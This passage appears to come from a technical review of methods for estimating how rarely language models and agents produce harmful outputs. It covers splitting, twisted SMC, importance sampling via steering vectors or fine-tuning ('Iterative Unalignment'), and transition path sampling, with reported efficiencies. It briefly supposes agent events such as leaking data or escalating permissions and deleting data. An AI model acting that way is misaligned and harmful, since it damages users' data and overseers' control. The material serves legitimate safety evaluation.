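| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76% | 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07% | 0.16% |

The weighted ensemble had a clear advantage over direct sampling only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three events. For hate and harassment, 2.3% of its final answers were harmful, a smaller share than ordinary sampling would produce. Five repetitions are too few to measure a standard deviation well, so the true efficiencies may be better or worse. The events were also common enough that 1,024 ordinary answers to the disinformation request would include about 27 harmful ones. The test provides little evidence about how the method performs on rare events in larger models.

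### Using the same texts for a new definition

With a weighted ensemble, the evaluator can also widen the definition of the event later without generating new texts. All the texts come from the original model, so adding up the weights of those that meet the new definition gives an unbiased estimate. Methods that sample from a distorted version of the model concentrate on the original event and may almost never produce the texts that the new definition adds.

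Liu and colleagues tested this on another story prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold in steps, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. At the lowest threshold, estimates from the three hybrid weighted ensembles were still within about 2% of the reference, and the estimate from the version that used only the toxicity score was 14% too high. Two rival methods gave estimates about 60% too low, an error much larger than the uncertainty of the reference, which is based on about 300 toxic stories. When testing an agent, the evaluator might first count only leaks by email and later include leaks through a public code repository, but she must not base that decision on what she saw in these runs.

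### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

One of the two competing methods, *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, also copies unfinished texts but uses a learned function, called a *twist*, instead of bins. The method comes from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024). The twist predicts how likely an unfinished text is to end in the desired result. The algorithm copies texts whose twist has risen and drops those whose twist has fallen, then corrects the weights. If a text's twist rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 while the average stays the same, the text gets about ten copies. The twist can also steer the choice of the next tokens. The ideal twist is the committor. As Yang and colleagues point out, training the twist requires examples of the event, so the method has the same difficulty as any learned progress score.

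In the main test with toxic stories, estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo averaged 1.37 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 4.31. By the formula used for the other efficiencies, the method was about 0.47 times as efficient as direct sampling. For the hate and harassment request, it estimated 0.79%, against a reference value of 3.79%, and for the illegal goods request, it found no harmful answers. Four members of the same team had published a multilevel version in August 2026, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, but Liu and colleagues did not include it in this comparison.

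Yang and colleagues also tried a variant without a learned twist to estimate the probability that a particular token appears somewhere in the output. They generated 20 two-token continuations of each unfinished text and scored the text by the target token's average log-probability along them. For ten events with probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, the average efficiency was 0.87 times that of direct sampling, because repeated copying had filled the population with descendants of a few high-scoring texts. Since the score was closely related to the event, this result is a reason for caution about splitting in general, although the continuations were only two tokens long.

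### Importance sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling avoids copying. The evaluator draws complete texts from an altered model $q$ that produces the event more often, and multiplies each one by a weight that corrects for the change:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i)$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability of text $y_i$ under the original model, and $\Phi(y_i)$ is 1 if the event occurs in it and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every dangerous text that the original can. Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts:

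$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat p]}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The number $r$ is the share of the altered model's texts in which the event occurs. The number $\chi^2$ measures how uneven the weights of these texts are, and is zero if the alteration made every dangerous text more probable by the same factor. With 128 texts and $r = 0.3$, the relative error is 13% if the weights are equal and 50% if $\chi^2$ is 9.

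In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make harmful answers more likely by adding a fixed vector to the original model's activations. To keep the importance weights more even, they can let this altered model write the first part of an answer and the original write the rest. They report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for example 500 samples for a probability of about 1 in 10,000. In the main test with toxic stories, where the event was about eight times rarer, Liu and colleagues' results imply an efficiency of about 0.63, below that of direct sampling.

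Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's weights by training. In each of 300 rounds, the current altered model generates 128 texts. A gradient step then raises a *surrogate*, a differentiable quantity that tends to increase with the event's probability. When the event is the appearance of a particular token, the surrogate is that token's average log-probability over all positions. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original and becomes stronger when the importance weights are too uneven. After training, the evaluator draws new texts from the final altered model, so the estimate doesn't depend on the training samples.

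The experiments covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in an output of 10 to 50 tokens, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, multilevel splitting needed about 1,100 texts to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repetitions, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Including training, multilevel splitting used about 950 times less computation.

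For more common events, training takes more computation than it saves. Iterative Unalignment took about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling when the event was three given words appearing in a fixed order, which had a probability of 2.6 in 1,000. The two methods took roughly the same amount at a probability of 3 in 100,000, and Iterative Unalignment took 1/35 as much at 1.25 in a million.

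These results are the best verified of any in this field, because Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could measure precisely. The probability that token $v$ appears in a text $y$ is the average over ordinary texts of

$$\sum_{\ell} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\;\mathbf{1}\{v \text{ has not yet appeared}\}$$

where $p(v \mid y_{<\ell})$ is the model's probability of writing $v$ at position $\ell$. Every text contributes to this average, even if the token never appears in it. With about a million texts, the reference for an event of 4 in a billion had a relative error of 0.74%. In principle, an evaluator with access to token probabilities could do the same for an agent if the dangerous event is one exact command. This would help with destructive commands that have no earlier sign, although it would miss every command with the same effect but different wording.

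The choice of events also made the test easier, since a token's own log-probability is an unusually good surrogate. For an agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, because the event cannot happen without it. A surrogate that is too broad mostly wastes samples, but one that leaves out a route to the event is worse, because training may make that route less likely than before. Texts that take that route then rarely appear but have very large weights, which causes the same apparent bias as a poor progress score in splitting.

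The weights observed during training can't reveal such a route. The training target was a weight unevenness equivalent to a $\chi^2$ of 9, which would give a relative error of around 50% with 128 texts. But for GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the factor of error within which 95% of estimates fell averaged about 15.

### Transition path sampling and extrapolation

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt *transition path sampling*, a method from physics. It starts from a complete text, cuts it at a random position, and has the original model write a new ending. The algorithm accepts the new text $y'$ in place of the old text $y$ with probability

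$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\,b\,(\phi(y')-\phi(y))}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is a score and $b$ sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. Dorman and colleagues run such walks at several values of $b$ and combine the results into an estimate for the original model.

Yang and colleagues tested this method on five token events, with somewhat more computation than their own method. It estimated a probability of 6.2 in 10,000 almost exactly. For an event with a true probability of 1.15 in 100,000, it gave 0.74 in 100,000, and Iterative Unalignment gave 0.75 in 100,000. For the three rarer events, with probabilities of 1.8 in a million or less, the walks never found the token, so the estimates were zero. The usual check for whether the walks have explored enough can miss this failure. Yang and colleagues used the same values of $b$ for every event, so tuning them to each event might make the method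 work for rarer ones.

Other researchers study risk that varies with the prompt. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes importance sampling that changes the distribution of random input texts, using either gradients or a random walk. Liu and colleagues explain that Erik Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), estimate the probability of a behaviour separately for many prompts, then extrapolate from the riskiest ones to the even riskier prompts that a larger deployment would include.

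Suppose one prompt in ten has a risk of at least 1 in a million, one in 100 has at least 1 in 100,000, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. If the pattern continues, one in 10,000 has a risk of at least 1 in 1,000. The evaluator can make this forecast without seeing such a prompt, but the data don't guarantee that the pattern continues. It might not if a new kind of prompt triggers the behaviour in some other way.

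### Use on whole agent runs

Importance sampling has an important advantage for agents, which is that it needs no snapshots. If $\pi$ is the original agent, $\pi'$ the altered one and $E$ the environment, the weight of a run is

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,E(o_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)\,E(o_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

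The environment's probabilities cancel, so the evaluator doesn't have to know them or to save and restore anything. But she does have to do complete runs of an agent that was deliberately made more dangerous, which requires a well-isolated environment.

Long runs are the main obstacle, because every token the agent writes multiplies the run's weight by another factor. Suppose each factor typically differs from its average by 5%, independently of the others. The weights would then typically vary by a factor of about 1.4 over 50 tokens, but by a factor of about 150 over 10,000 tokens, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. Iterative Unalignment's accuracy held up fairly well between 10 and 50 tokens, but agents often write thousands. If the altered model were used for only a few steps before switching back to the original, as in Angell and colleagues' method, only those steps would contribute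 factors to the weight.

Splitting has no such product, because the original agent takes every step. It also works with models available only through a provider's interface. An evaluator who copies runs between steps needs only the saved context and a snapshot of the environment, and a judge can supply the score. But the hybrid bins that did best on toxic stories require access to activations. Liu and colleagues suggest grouping texts with a separate embedding model when activations are unavailable, but they have not tested this.

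| Method | What the evaluator needs | Obstacle on long agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, score only | snapshots, a score for unfinished runs | early steps may give the score nothing to go on |
| Weighted ensemble, hybrid | snapshots, activations, a score | activations may reflect the task more than the danger |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | snapshots, examples of the event, token probabilities if the twist steers the agent | learning the twist from very few examples |
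| Altered activations | activations, token probabilities, examples of the behaviour | uneven weights |
| Iterative Unalignment | the model's weights, gradients, a surrogate | uneven weights, events with no obvious surrogate |
| Transition path sampling | snapshots at every possible cut, a score for complete runs | long sequential walks that may never reach the event |
| Extrapolation | measured risks for many tasks | risks too small to measure on most tasks |

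The last column is a judgement based on how the methods work, since neither Liu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested an agent that uses tools. The weighted ensemble with a judge's score would be the easiest to try because it needs the least access to the model. It is also the version that did worse than direct sampling on toxic stories, so an evaluator should first compare it with direct sampling on a more common event.
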